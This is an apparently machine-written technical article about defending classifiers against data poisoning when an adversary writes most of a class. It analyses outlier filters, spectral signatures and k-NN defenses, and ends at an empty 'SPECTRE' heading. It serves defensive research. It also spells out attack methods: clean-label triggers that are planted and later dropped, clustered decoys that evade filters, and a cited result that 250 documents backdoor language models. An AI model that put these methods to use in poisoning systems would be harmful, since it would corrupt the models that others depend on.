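# Data poisoning defenses when an adversary writes most of a training class

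## Measuring how much of a class the adversary wrote

In data poisoning, an adversary plants or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model errs in a way the adversary chose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and lists several real-world attacks. Around 2016, for instance, attackers sent millions of emails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that their later messages would get past it.

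A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. To build one, somebody collects and labels examples, then runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels about as well as they can. The examples that share a label form a class. The model learns what a class means only from these examples, so whoever supplies them influences that meaning.

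Most defenses against poisoning lean on the expectation that honest examples outnumber planted ones in every class. For photographs from thousands of strangers that is a fair bet. It is a poor one when the classifier has to recognise a single watched party, because that party produces everything anyone collects about it. Call this person or organisation the target. The target is also the adversary: it knows that someone is collecting its messages, and it wants the resulting model to fail. (Papers on backdoors use "target class" for something different, the label that the attacker wants the model to output.)

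Suppose a collector has 100,000 messages. The ordinary class contains 98,000 messages from all sorts of people, and the target's class contains 2,000 from a channel that belongs to the target. The target wrote 1,800 of its messages to mislead the model. The other 200 are honest examples, meaning that they reflect how the target writes when it isn't trying to mislead anyone. A classifier trained on this set can make two kinds of error. A miss is a target's message classified as ordinary, and a false alarm is an ordinary message classified as the target's.

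### Poisons with wrong labels and poisons with right ones

The crudest poison is a training example with the wrong label, and an attacker who controls the labels hardly needs anything subtler. The target in the example doesn't control them, because the collector knows whose channel it tapped and labels the messages correctly. That leaves the target with clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct and only the content misleads.

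*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that a malicious source of training data can prevent a learner from producing an accurate classifier even when every label is correct. Its attacks worked against worm-signature generators and Bayesian spam filters. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant of the spam attack in which the attacker fills its spam with words that legitimate email contains. The messages are correctly labeled as spam, but the filter comes to associate everyday words with spam and starts to score legitimate mail as suspicious. Malware classifiers have the same weakness, because attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform and let antivirus software label them. NIST records an incident on one such platform, VirusTotal, in which submissions of similar but not identical ransomware samples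 led to misclassification of the whole family.

A backdoor is a learned rule that changes a model's output when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) built several on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 5,000 small training images for each of ten labels. For one, they changed a single pixel in pictures of planes, labelled the pictures as birds and added them to the training set. With 250 poisoned images, a model could stay as accurate as a clean one on normal pictures and still mislabel about 90% of pictures with the trigger.

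Backdoor attacks can also be clean-label, meaning the attacker hides the trigger in examples that already belong to the class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, call these attacks stealthier but harder to carry out, because the attacker must corrupt a larger portion of the data. That is an obstacle for an outsider but not for a target that writes its own class. The target could put a particular phrase in every message while the collector is gathering data, let the model learn to rely on it, and drop it when it wants to pass as ordinary.

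A defense tries to produce a model that behaves as if it had been trained without the poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) says that a defense that cleans the data should make the attack fail, keep accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data, and discard few examples. These goals conflict, since deleting most of the data would stop the attack but ruin the model. Other defenses leave the data unchanged and instead inspect or repair the trained model, or change the training procedure so that bad examples do less harm.

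### Share of the class, share of the dataset

The class share ε is the poisoned fraction of one class, and α = 1 − ε is the honest fraction. The clean-majority assumption is that ε is below one half in every class. In the example, the target's class has ε = 1,800/2,000 = 0.9.

Some defenses assume, without always saying so, that poisoned examples are a minority of the class. Tran and colleagues state the assumption openly. They model each corrupted label as a large number of clean inputs plus a small number of planted ones, and their definitions require the planted fraction ε to be less than 1/2. Guo and colleagues, who also measure poison as a fraction of the whole class that contains it, point out the same assumption in activation clustering, an early and popular detector. That method splits each class into two groups and, if the sizes differ enough, flags the smaller one as poisoned. Both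 methods depend on the poisoned group being small, although Han and colleagues place them among defenses that "assume nothing" and neither needs trusted labels or verified examples. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the general point for federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model by sending in updates. It states that any defense that relies on majority structure needs an honest majority, because malicious participants who form a majority can define what normal behaviour looks like.

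Why count within the class? In the example the poison makes up 1.8% of the training set, which sounds like a rounding error. But the 98,000 ordinary messages hold no information about how the target writes. Let D be the distribution of the target's honest messages, W the distribution of its misleading ones and O that of ordinary messages. What the model sees under the target's label is the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW. An ideal classifier, one that makes as few errors as possible on data like its training set, gives a message x to the target when

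2,000 · F(x) > 98,000 · O(x),

which is the same as

200 · D(x) + 1,800 · W(x) > 98,000 · O(x).

If an honest message resembles none of the decoys, then W(x) = 0 and the classifier attributes it to the target only if it is more than 490 times as typical of the target's honest writing as of ordinary writing. The threshold would be 49 times if all 2,000 messages in the class were honest. The classifier also raises false alarms on any subject that is more than about 54 times as common among the decoys as in ordinary traffic, which is not hard for the adversary to arrange if the subject is narrow. A real network only approximates this rule, but the rule shows why the poison's share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of the damage. If the collector added a million more ordinary messages, the poison would shrink to less than 0.2% of the training set, yet the classifier would miss more of the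 target's messages.

When all the poison is in one class, its share of that class equals its share of the dataset divided by the class's share of the dataset. The target's class is 2% of the messages, so poison that makes up 1.8% of the dataset makes up 90% of the class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each label has a tenth of the images, so 250 planted images are about 0.5% of the dataset and 5% of the label. The difference between the two shares can be far larger. *Nightshade* (2023) describes an attack on image generators that exploits what the paper calls concept sparsity. Images related to "dog" make up about 0.1% of a typical training set, and those related to "fantasy" make up 0.04%. An attacker who wants to corrupt one concept only needs to offset the clean data for that concept and closely related ones.

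A defense that caps the attacker's share may apply the cap to the whole training set rather than to each class. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) allows the attacker to alter at most n/2 − 1 of n training samples, or 49,999 of 100,000 messages. A target with 2,000 messages in that set could poison all of them and use about 4% of the allowance.

A small share of poisoned examples can also do harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents compromised language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The paper tested language models, not classifiers of one party's messages, but recording the number of suspect examples alongside the percentage is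 still worthwhile and takes little effort.

### Writing a message and writing it to mislead

The target wrote all 2,000 messages in its class and poisoned 1,800 of them. The collector can establish from its own records who wrote each message, but it cannot tell from the messages which ones the target manipulated, because that depends on what the target was trying to do when it wrote them.

People are bad at spotting poison even when it is a physical alteration. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that changed the content and left the label intact. Decoy messages should be even harder to spot because they need not be altered versions of anything, and a message about an invented meeting reads like one about a real meeting.

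According to NIST, data sanitization, the practice of cleaning a training set before use, is based on the insight that poisoned samples typically differ from regular samples that adversaries do not control. The target's class has no samples outside the adversary's control. Even the 200 honest messages were written by the target, which could have written them differently.

Recent detectors no longer require the defender to know the poisoned share in advance, but they require clean samples instead. *SCR* (2026) assumes no knowledge of the poisoning ratio, the attack type or the trigger, but it needs a small set of labelled clean reference samples. Guo and colleagues need a few benign samples for every class. A collector can probably find some for the ordinary class. For the target's class, it would need messages that it knows the target did not shape, and in the example it has none.

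### The audit

A collector can put an upper limit on ε by auditing records of where the examples came from, without looking at the examples' content.

1. List the sources behind each class. A source is whoever could decide what the examples contain. Ten accounts that the target runs are one source, and a message that a third person forwards from the target still has the target as its source.
2. Count the examples whose source the target does not control. If there is doubt about a source, assign it to the target.
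3. Treat everything else as possibly poisoned. If m of the n examples in a class come from outside the target's control, then ε ≤ 1 − m/n.
4. Repeat the count for subgroups within the class.

For the target's class in the example, m = 0 and the limit is 100%. The true figure is 90%, but only the target knows that. Suppose instead that 150 of the 200 honest messages had reached the collector by some route the target could not influence. The limit would fall to 1,850/2,000, or 92.5%, closer to the truth and still above it. (Sources of that sort are also the natural remedy, where they exist.)

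A limit of 100% means that any defense that needs a clean majority depends, for this class, on the target's good conduct. The class may still be clean, since some targets write normally throughout.

A mistake in the second step can make a mostly poisoned class look mostly clean. Suppose the collector credits 1,200 of the 2,000 messages to an informant it believes is independent, but the target is feeding the informant. The audited share is then 800/2,000, or 40%, and the collector concludes that most of the class is clean when 90% of it is poison. Dataset provenance, which NIST recommends against targeted poisoning, therefore serves a different purpose here than usual. A signed record that a message arrived unaltered from the target's channel protects it from tampering by outsiders, but against the target itself, the record only helps the collector count the suspect examples.

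The ordinary class needs the same audit, though it takes more judgement. No collector can verify who wrote each of 98,000 messages, and the target may run accounts that nobody has linked to it. But the target would have to write as many messages as everyone else in the class combined to make up half of it. If its 1,800 decoys had been in this class, they would have made up less than 2% of it.

### Subgroups the adversary owns

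An adversary can write a small share of a class but almost all of a subgroup within it. Suppose another target also has 2,000 messages in the class, and the adversary poisoned only 300 of them, or 15%. If all 300 are about shipments and the class contains 320 messages on that subject, the adversary wrote 94% of the shipment messages the model will learn from. Only 20 of the 1,700 honest messages are about shipments.

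Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave this kind of attack its name and measured it. The aim is to make a model fail on one kind of input while it stays accurate on everything else. They picked out subgroups in two ways. One used recorded attributes, such as education, race and gender in a census dataset. The other used clustering, in which an algorithm groups examples whose representations lie close together, a representation being the list of numbers by which a trained network describes an input in one of its inner layers. Then they added poison in proportion to the size of the subgroup. At a poison rate of 1 there are as many planted points as honest ones, so the adversary owns half the subgroup; at a rate of 2 it owns two thirds. (The paper writes this rate as α, which is not the honest fraction.)

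On CIFAR-10, 126 planted points in a training set of 25,000 images produced an error of 74% on one subgroup. In the experiment closest to the running example, the researchers retrained a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At a rate of 2, the error rose by about 51 percentage points on the worst-hit subgroup and by an average of 30 points across the five worst. Accuracy on all other reviews dropped by less than one point, so a collector watching overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack. When the researchers retrained only the last part of the network, the error on the worst-hit subgroup rose by only about 20 points at a rate of 2, and by under 5 at lower rates.

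These attacks flip labels, so their error rates don't transfer to a class where every label is correct, but the method of counting poison as a share of the subgroup does. In a small demonstration, Jagielski and colleagues took three subgroups of 20 points each and added 30 poisons to one of them. The poison made up a third of all the data and 60% of that subgroup. They then ran TRIM, a defense that repeatedly discards the examples the model fits worst. TRIM discarded the subgroup's real points as if they were poison, and the damage increased.

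They also prove a limit for learners that make one decision per subgroup. If n examples fall into k subgroups, at most n/k poisons are enough to make the learner more likely than not to return a different model than it would from clean data. It is less clear how well this limit applies in practice, because no subgroup in their experiments fell to zero accuracy even at a rate of 2, which suggests that real networks do not decide purely subgroup by subgroup. The proof also covers only automatic defenses. Someone with varied, carefully annotated test examples might notice the attack if they knew which subgroups to include.

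An auditor has to limit how finely to divide a class, because once each subgroup holds a single message, the adversary's share is always 0 or 100%. The obvious subgroups to audit are those whose loss would matter to the collector, such as subjects, channels or languages. Clusters are also worth including, because Jagielski and colleagues found that clustering nearly always picked out more vulnerable subgroups than recorded attributes did. They tried between 50 and 400 clusters and saw little difference, except that with 400 some subgroups had no members left in the test set. The auditor should then report the highest limit rather than the average, because *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that subgroups of the same census dataset varied widely in how easily they could be poisoned.

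Subgroup counts also guard against a defense's mistakes. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) advises checking any poison filter within honest subgroups, because a filter with a raised error rate can remove legitimate data from an unusual subgroup. In the target's class, the unusual subgroup is the 200 honest messages.

### Minority, majority, nothing honest left

A class, or a subgroup that someone wants the model to recognise, can be in one of three situations, and what a defense can achieve depends on which one.

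When ε is below one half, most of the class is clean, as defenses usually assume. The open questions are how well a given method uses that assumption and whether the poison looks different enough from the clean data to find.

With a poisoned majority, ε is one half or more but some honest examples remain, as in the running example, where α = 0.1. Majority-based defenses become unreliable, but the class still contains useful information. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) showed that accurate estimation is often possible even when the honest fraction is small, if the learner may return a list of candidate answers or has a few verified points to choose between them. Later work, such as *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), aims for more precise candidates.

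A class with no honest examples has ε = 1 and no honest fraction for such methods to find. The audit cannot distinguish this case from a poisoned majority or from a class the target never poisoned. If the target had written all 2,000 messages as decoys, the collector's records and the limit of 100% would be the same.

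## Outlier filters

The simplest way to clean a class is to work out what a typical member looks like and delete the examples that look least like it. As Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, poison that resembles the clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker has to make it different in some way. Such a filter has four steps.

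1. Estimate the centre of each class by averaging its examples. An example here is a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs in a message, so the average is a list of the same length.
2. Score every example by its distance from the centre of its own class.
3. Drop the examples with the highest scores. The defender usually fixes a share in advance, say the top 5% of each class, because it doesn't know how much poison there is.
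4. Train the classifier on what is left.

Two versions of the score are common. Let x be an example, μ the centre of its own class and ν the centre of the other class. The sphere rule keeps x if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

and the slab rule keeps x if

|(x − μ) · (μ − ν)| ≤ s,

where r and s are thresholds that the defender sets for each class. The sphere rule measures ordinary straight-line distance. The slab rule ignores every direction except the line that joins the two centres, and it closes a gap in the sphere rule. Honest messages differ from one another in hundreds of words, so r has to be large, and an attacker can spend that whole distance on the few words that separate the classes. Such a message passes the sphere rule and still pulls hard on the classifier. The slab rule can catch it, because it measures only the direction in which the message is extreme.

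### Where the centre ends up

The filter depends on its first step, an average that includes the poisoned examples. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that somebody must corrupt to move the estimate as far as they like. For the mean this is practically zero, since a single large enough number among 100 can move it any distance. For the median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, it is one half.

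Take 100 examples, each of them a single number. The honest ones lie near 0 and the poisoned ones near 10.

| Poisoned examples | Mean | Median | Distance from the mean (honest / poisoned) | Distance from the median (honest / poisoned) | Deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 / 9 | 0 / 10 | poisoned |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 10 | poisoned |
| 60 | 6 | 10 | 6 / 4 | 10 / 0 | honest |
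| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 / 1 | 10 / 0 | honest |

When more than half of a class is poisoned, the honest examples are the outliers. In a class of 90 poisoned and ten honest examples, a filter that drops the ten examples with the highest outlier scores deletes all the honest ones and leaves only poison. Using the median instead of the mean does not help, because the median lies even closer to the poisoned examples.

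The median works better than the mean when the poison is a minority and the attacker is a little cleverer. Suppose 90 honest examples are at 0, nine poisoned ones are at 10 and one is at 1,000. The mean is 10.9, which is 10.9 from the honest examples but only 0.9 from the nine poisoned ones at 10. A filter that drops the ten examples farthest from the mean therefore removes the extreme one and nine honest ones. A second pass would help, because the mean of the remaining 90 is 1. The median is 0, so a filter based on it removes all ten poisoned examples the first time. But no estimate that shifts along with the data has a breakdown point above one half, because beyond that the poisoned examples look just as the honest ones would if they were the majority.

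In the running example, the target's class is 10% honest messages and 90% decoys. If the average honest message and the average decoy are a distance d apart, the centre of the class lies 0.9d from the honest average and 0.1d from the decoy average. If the two groups are also compact and well apart, a filter that drops 5% of the class deletes 100 messages, all honest, and raises the poisoned share from 90% to almost 95%. Dropping 10% deletes every honest message. Decoys that scatter over many subjects could score high enough for the filter to remove some of them, but the target decides how much they scatter.

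### Defenders who know the centre and defenders who estimate it

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared two defenders to test how much it helps to know the true class centres. Both apply the sphere and slab rules together, then train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The first defender knows the true centres, which no real defender does. The second estimates them by averaging the training data, including the poison. The attacker sees the clean data, knows the defender's procedure, and adds examples with labels of its choosing.

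The attack algorithm repeatedly finds the point that the current model fits worst among those that would pass the filter, adds it to the poison, and updates the model. When the filter is fixed, the same calculation gives an approximate upper limit on the damage any attack could do. The limit holds as long as test data resemble the training data and the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter.

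"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tests two image datasets: MNIST-1-7, with 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish, with 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. When the defender knew the true centres, no attack tested with 30% poison pushed the test error above 4% on either dataset, and the upper bounds were 7% and 10%. When the defender had to estimate the centres, the same amount of poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7, which is close to guessing, and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

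On MNIST-1-7, the attack on the second defender put nearly all its poison in one spot, which moved the centre of the poisoned class and so rotated the line between the two class centres. The slab rule then measured along the wrong direction, and the poison could sit far on the other side of the opposite class without looking unusual. The sphere rule alone was too loose to stop it.

These results did not require a poisoned majority. Steinhardt and colleagues measure poison as a percentage of the clean data, so 30% means 30 planted examples for every 100 clean ones. Even if all the poison went into the smaller of the two nearly equal MNIST-1-7 classes, it would make up only about 38% of that class. At 5% poison or less, they could still certify both image sets as safe with estimated centres.

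Text was harder to defend. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The defender in this case knew the true centres, so a better estimate of them would not have prevented the increase. The researchers attribute it to the vocabulary of 89,527 words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The irrelevant words enlarge the region that the filter accepts without moving the classes further apart, which gives the attacker more room.

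Knowing the true centres was enough to protect two image datasets but not a dataset of reviews. Anyone collecting messages should give the review result more weight. They should also not expect a certificate of this kind for their own data, because the calculation needs the clean training set and Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to assess defenses at the design stage.

### Losing with 97% clean data

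Koh and colleagues tested whether an attacker with a small share of the data could get past the second, realistic defender, who used one of five filters. Two were the sphere and slab rules. A third dropped the examples that a model trained on all the data fits worst, a fourth dropped those that don't fit the few main patterns of variation in the data, and a fifth dropped those far from their five nearest neighbours. The defender fitted each filter to the poisoned data and dropped 5% of each class. The attacker added 3%, so each filter removed more examples than the attacker had added.

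An attack counted as a success only if it raised the test error against all five filters. The best attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam-classification dataset of 4,137 emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. If all of the poison had gone into a single class, it would have made up about 9% of the spam in Enron and about 6% of either class in IMDB. These filters need a clean majority in each class, but that is far from sufficient, since they failed even though both classes were more than 90% clean.

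Attackers evade these filters partly by placing the poisoned points close together. A filter that looks for isolated points won't flag a point with a dozen near-copies beside it, and a model is more likely to fit a cluster than a single point, which lowers the cluster's score on the loss filter. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering need not reduce the attacker's influence over the model. For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, under mild conditions on the filter, anything an attacker can achieve with many different points it can also achieve with copies of two, one in each class. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

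Clustering the poisoned points doesn't defeat the sphere and slab rules, whose centres barely move when 3% of the data is poisoned. The attacker instead searches only among points that these rules accept. Two of the three attacks first choose a bad model, one that makes many errors on the test data but fits the clean training data reasonably well, and then compute which acceptable points would lead training towards it. The final model fits these poisoned points well, so discarding badly fitted examples doesn't remove them either. One of the two attacks took 27 seconds on an ordinary processor to raise the error on Enron to 17%.

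These results assume an attacker who knows the test set and the defender's training procedure. When the defender trained with a different procedure or a different measure of error, the loss filter cut the damage considerably, but the other four remained ineffective. The attacks also did less damage to the image sets at 3%. One of them raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and barely affected MNIST-1-7.

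More importantly for the running example, Koh and colleagues' attacker picks the labels, which the target can't do. But a group of similar examples still makes each of its members look normal. Koh and colleagues had to arrange this very carefully because they had so few points, while a target with 1,800 of the 2,000 messages forms such a group without any special effort.

### Asking the neighbours

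A filter can compare each example with its nearest neighbours instead of with a centre. The neighbour filter in the last experiment used only distances, which is why it failed on clusters. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that compares labels instead. It finds the k training examples whose representations are closest to a given example's, and drops that example if its label isn't the most common one among them.

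The filter was designed for clean-label attacks in which the attacker wants a model to misclassify one specific picture. Suppose the picture shows an airplane and the attacker wants the model to label it "frog". The attacker takes real frog pictures and alters them slightly, so that they still look like frogs to a person but their representations lie close to the airplane's. Training then shifts the decision boundary to keep these frogs on the frog side, which puts the airplane on that side too. The filter can detect the altered frogs because most of their neighbours are airplanes.

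The filter removed 799 of 800 poisons from one attack of this type, along with 0.6% of the clean images. Dropping the images furthest from their class centres caught only 395 of those poisons. Against a stronger attack, the filter removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. Both attacks were small, though. The first put 50 poisons in each training set, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 class, and the second poisoned 5 of the 50 images in a class.

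Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to more than twice the number of poisons, so that the poisons can't outvote the other examples around them. They also found that the filter protected less well when the attacked picture's class had fewer than about 70% as many examples as the other classes, because there were too few examples of that class to outvote the poisons. Duplicating the small class's examples until it matched the others in size fixed this.

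Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, tested the Deep k-NN filter against a better attack. They put 5, 10 or 25 poisons into a set of 500 images, 50 for each label. With 10 poisons and no defense, the attack succeeded 58% of the time. Deep k-NN cut that to 27% at k = 10 and to nearly zero at k = 22, where it deleted about 31 images to remove 10 poisons. But most of the poisons passed undetected when they outnumbered the honest examples of the attacked picture's true class (airplanes), as opposed to the class the poisons were labeled as.

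The rule that drops examples far from the class centre did much worse in the same tests. When 25 poisons made up half of the class with their label, removing 40% of the whole dataset cut the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. This is roughly what one would expect from the breakdown point.

No k meets both conditions for the target's class, because twice the number of poisons is 3,600 and the class has only 2,000 members. Once k passes about 4,000, no message in the class can have a majority of neighbours with its own label, so the filter deletes the entire class, including the honest messages. Just below that, an honest message survives only if most of the decoys are among its nearest neighbours. With a small k such as 50, about 25 similar decoys are enough to keep each other from being deleted, and the target has 1,800. Copying the small class until it matches the ordinary class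 doesn't help either, because the small class is the poisoned one. It would take 49 copies of every message, which turns 1,800 decoys into 88,200.

The filter works better when the decoys imitate a subject that ordinary people write about often, because ordinary messages then surround the decoys and a moderate k will remove them. Decoys about a subject few others write about are harder to remove. Aghakhani and colleagues tested a version of this by attacking pictures of flowers, which belonged to none of the training classes. At k = 50 the filter stopped the attack completely for ordinary pictures, but the attack on flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a k above 150, which removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

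A related filter, which changes an example's label to match its neighbours instead of deleting the example, has similar problems. Li, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, point out that it fails when a poison's neighbours are also poisons. They add that choosing k, the number of neighbours, well requires a clean validation set, which a collector doesn't have for the target's class.

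### Isolated examples and misplaced clusters

Later filters define outliers differently. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) use gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's parameters during training. When they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 planted images, about 8% of the poisons were enough for the attack to succeed. These effective poisons were not the examples the model fitted worst, so filters that drop badly fitted examples mostly removed clean data. But their gradients were isolated, because each pushed the model in a direction that hardly any other example shared.

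At intervals during training, EPIC picks representative examples in each class, assigns every other example to the nearest representative, and drops any representative with no examples assigned to it. It needs no clean data, and it sharply reduced the success of several strong attacks with only a slight loss of accuracy. Those attacks usually altered less than 1% of the training data. In CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the data means 500 images, which make up 10% of a class because they share one label.

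In the experiments so far, poison never made up more than about half of the class that carried its label, and in most it was a tenth or less. If it made up 90%, there is good reason to expect EPIC to do harm, because EPIC removes isolated examples. Decoys written to a common pattern would have many close neighbors, while an unusual honest message might have none.

Li and colleagues' method depends less on how much of the class is poisoned. It models each class as a mixture of clusters. For each cluster, it tests whether the whole training set becomes easier to describe if the cluster is removed or its examples move to another class that fits them better. If so, the method treats the examples that moved as poison and removes them. The defender doesn't need to know which class is poisoned, and more than one may be. The method is meant for attacks that lower overall accuracy, often by labeling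 one class's examples as another.

That comparison doesn't require the honest messages to outnumber the decoys, so it is more promising here than measuring distance from the centre. It would remove decoys that read like ordinary traffic, even if there were 1,800 of them, because they fit the ordinary class better. It would also remove any honest messages in which the target writes like everybody else. But it would not remove decoys about an invented subject, in a vocabulary that nobody else uses, because they fit no other class.

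## Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Poisoned examples are often easier to tell from clean ones in a trained network's representations than in the raw data. Training strengthens features that predict the label, and a trigger that appears in only one class predicts that class very well. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, train a network on the suspect data, take the representations of all the examples in one class, and look for a group that stands apart from the rest.

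### The direction in which a class varies most

Tran and colleagues call the trace that a backdoor leaves in these representations a spectral signature. Their method has seven steps.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For one class, take every example's representation R(x) from one of the later layers, and compute the average R̄.
3. Subtract the average from each representation, so that the class is centred on zero.
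4. Find the top singular vector v of the centred representations, which is the direction in which they vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every class, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

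Like the slab rule, the score uses only one direction, but the examples of a single class determine that direction. The method needs the network. When Tran and colleagues ran it on the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

They support the method with a lemma. Let D and W again be the distributions of the honest and the poisoned examples, this time as representations, with averages μ_D and μ_W. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If ε is below one half and

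‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold separates the two groups well. Fewer than a fraction ε of the honest examples score above it, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones score below it.

Along the line joining the two averages, the spread inside each group contributes at most σ² to the class's variance, and the gap between the groups contributes ε(1 − ε)Δ², where Δ is the distance between the averages. If the gap is wide enough, it adds more variance than the spread inside the groups can produce in any other direction, so v must point roughly along the line. The class average lies close to the honest group because that group is larger, and the poisoned examples lie far from it.

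Rarer poison must lie further from the clean data for this to work. The lemma requires a gap of about 11σ at ε = 0.05 and about 3.5σ when ε is just under one half. The lemma describes whole distributions, but for a finite training set, Tran and colleagues prove a weaker version that requires ε below one quarter and a squared distance of at least 10σ²/ε.

### When the larger group is the poison

Suppose v runs along the line between the two averages. The class average is then εΔ from the honest average and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one, so a typical honest example scores ε²Δ² and a typical poisoned one scores (1 − ε)²Δ². With Δ = 10, the scores change with ε as follows.

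| Class share ε | Honest score | Poisoned score | Variance from the gap | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 4.75 | poisoned |
| 0.3 | 9 | 49 | 21 | poisoned |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | tie |
| 0.6 | 36 | 16 | 24 | honest |
| 0.9 | 81 | 1 | 9 | honest |

The difference between the two scores is (1 − 2ε)Δ², which is zero when ε is one half and negative when ε is larger. The published proof of the lemma omits the factor 1 − 2ε from one step, so the lemma as stated is too generous when ε is close to one half. The omission matters much less at the small shares that Tran and colleagues tested.

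The gap adds more variance at ε = 0.9 than at 0.05, so the method would easily find the right direction in the target's class. It would then delete the genuine examples, because they score highest when decoys are the majority. A collector who knew this could reverse the rule and keep the high scorers. But ε(1 − ε)Δ² has the same value at 0.1 and 0.9, so the collector can't use the size of the signature to tell which case applies.

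The rule also removes too many examples. At ε = 0.6, a class of 2,000 messages contains 800 honest ones. The rule removes 1,800 messages, starting with the honest ones, so the 200 that remain are all decoys. When ε is 2/3 or more, 1.5ε is at least 1 and the rule deletes the entire class. For the target's class, the formula gives 2,700 messages to remove from a class of 2,000.

A collector who doesn't know the true share would probably enter a smaller one and get much the same result as with a filter based on distance from the centre. If both groups are compact, a guess of 5% removes 150 honest messages and a guess of 10% removes every honest message.

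Decoys that cover several unrelated subjects can change v, the direction along which the class varies most. Then v may mainly separate two of those subjects and capture little of the difference between decoys and honest messages.

At ε = 1 the class contains only one group, so the gap between groups contributes nothing to the variance. The method still finds the direction of greatest variation, perhaps message length or subject, and removes the examples furthest along it.

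### Tests with a poisoned minority

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images of one CIFAR-10 class, so poison made up 4.8% or 9.1% of the enlarged class. The trigger was a pixel or a small X or L shape, and they varied its position and colour and the pair of labels.

In the main results of "Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks", the undefended models gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of images with the trigger. The defense usually removed all but a handful of the poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the retrained model mislabelled only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

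Measurements on planes mislabelled as birds illustrate the method's advantage over a filter based on distance from the centre. The poison moved the class's average representation, which had a length of about 79, by only about 6 units, but it raised the largest singular value by 35%.

Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to test whether variety among the honest examples would hide the poison. The method still removed every poisoned car from the merged class. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who collects a real person's messages, since people write about more than one topic.

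Those poisons were all mislabelled, but in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested the method on correctly labelled ones. To make a poisoned picture of a dog, for example, they slightly changed the pixels of a real dog picture until its representation came close to that of a picture of a different object with a small coloured patch on it. The poisoned picture still looked like a dog, and the trigger patch appeared nowhere in the training data. The attack cut accuracy on patched pictures from 98.7% to 43.7%.

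The defense test added 100 poisoned pictures to a class of 800, so poison made up 11% of the class. The defender was told which class was poisoned and removed the 135 pictures that scored highest. In eight of ten pairs of image categories, all 135 were clean. In the other two pairs, the method removed 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned pictures.

Removing 135 of the 900 pictures at random would have caught about 15 poisons on average, so in nine of the ten pairs the method did worse than chance. Saha and colleagues attributed this to the small difference between the poisoned and clean pictures in the network's representations. The training procedure probably contributed, because in their main experiments they retrained only the last layer of an existing network, so the earlier layers could not amplify the difference.

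The poison here was a small minority, well within the lemma's limit on ε, but the lemma's other condition, a large gap between the two groups, was not met. The target's decoys also have correct labels, and they need not form a group far from its honest messages. So even a collector who could show that ε was 0.11 could not be sure that the method would find the decoys.

### SPECTRE

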